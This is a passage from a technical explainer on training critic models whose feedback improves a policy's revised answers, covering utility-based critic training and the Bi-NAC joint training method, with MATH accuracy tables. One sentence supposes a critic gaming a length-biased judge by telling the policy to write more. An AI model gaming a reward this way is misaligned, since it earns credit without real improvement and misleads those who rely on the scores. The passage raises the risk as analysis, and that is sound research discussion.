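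Training the critic to raise this utility, with a KL penalty, takes a lot of computation. Each response needs 20 revisions, five for each of four critiques, and 40 comparisons, because each revision is compared in both orders.

The table gives results with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the critic. GPT-4 compared the revisions with the original responses. The last column gives accuracy on MATH after revision, which was 17.1% before.

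| Critic | Preference for the revision | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 75.8% | 25.4% |
| Trained on which critiques a model prefers | 72.9% | 21.9% |
| Trained on utility | 84.3% | 32.3% |

Training on preferred critiques made the critic less useful than no training. Human evaluators liked its critiques better than those of the other baselines, but these didn't lead to better revisions. The critiques were often thorough but vague about what to change. A developer who wants rationales to guide revision therefore shouldn't choose them by how good they look.

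Utility still depends on a judge. If that judge gives long answers higher scores, the critic can earn reward by telling the policy to write more, which would move reward hacking from the policy to the critic.

### Training the critic and the policy together

A critique's usefulness also depends on how well the policy can follow it, which changes during training. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, train both models at once in a method called Bi-NAC. The policy answers, the critic comments, and the policy answers again. Both models then receive a reward of 1 if the second answer is correct. With $\phi$ for the critic's weights, $\theta$ for the policy's and $J$ for the expected reward, the goal is

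$$\max_{\phi}\, J(\phi, \theta^*(\phi)), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta} J(\phi, \theta).$$

The critic should write the critiques that lead to the most correct answers once the policy has adapted to them. Because both models have the same objective, the best pair is the one that maximizes $J$. The two-level structure can change how training reaches that pair, but not which pair is best.

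Singh and colleagues tested variants of the method on MATH-500 with Llama-3.2-1B.

| Critic | Policy | Accuracy of the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.0% |
| Fixed, generic feedback | Trained | 39.6% |
| Trained | Trained, without the two-level objective | 41.8% |
| Trained | Trained, full method | 46.6% |

Training both models worked better than training either one alone. In the comparison with fixed feedback (39.6% against 46.6%), that feedback was a general instruction, such as to think carefully, so the result doesn't show how well a trained policy would do with specific critiques from a good but fixed critic.

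Bi-NAC didn't need a separate critic. A single 1-billion-parameter model that criticised its own answers reached 46.8% after 16.5 hours of training, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 41.4% after 18.5 hours. But GRPO's result is for a single answer, whereas Bi-NAC has to generate an answer, a critique and a revision each time someone uses it. To get the better answer without the extra steps, a developer would still have to train the policy on the revisions.
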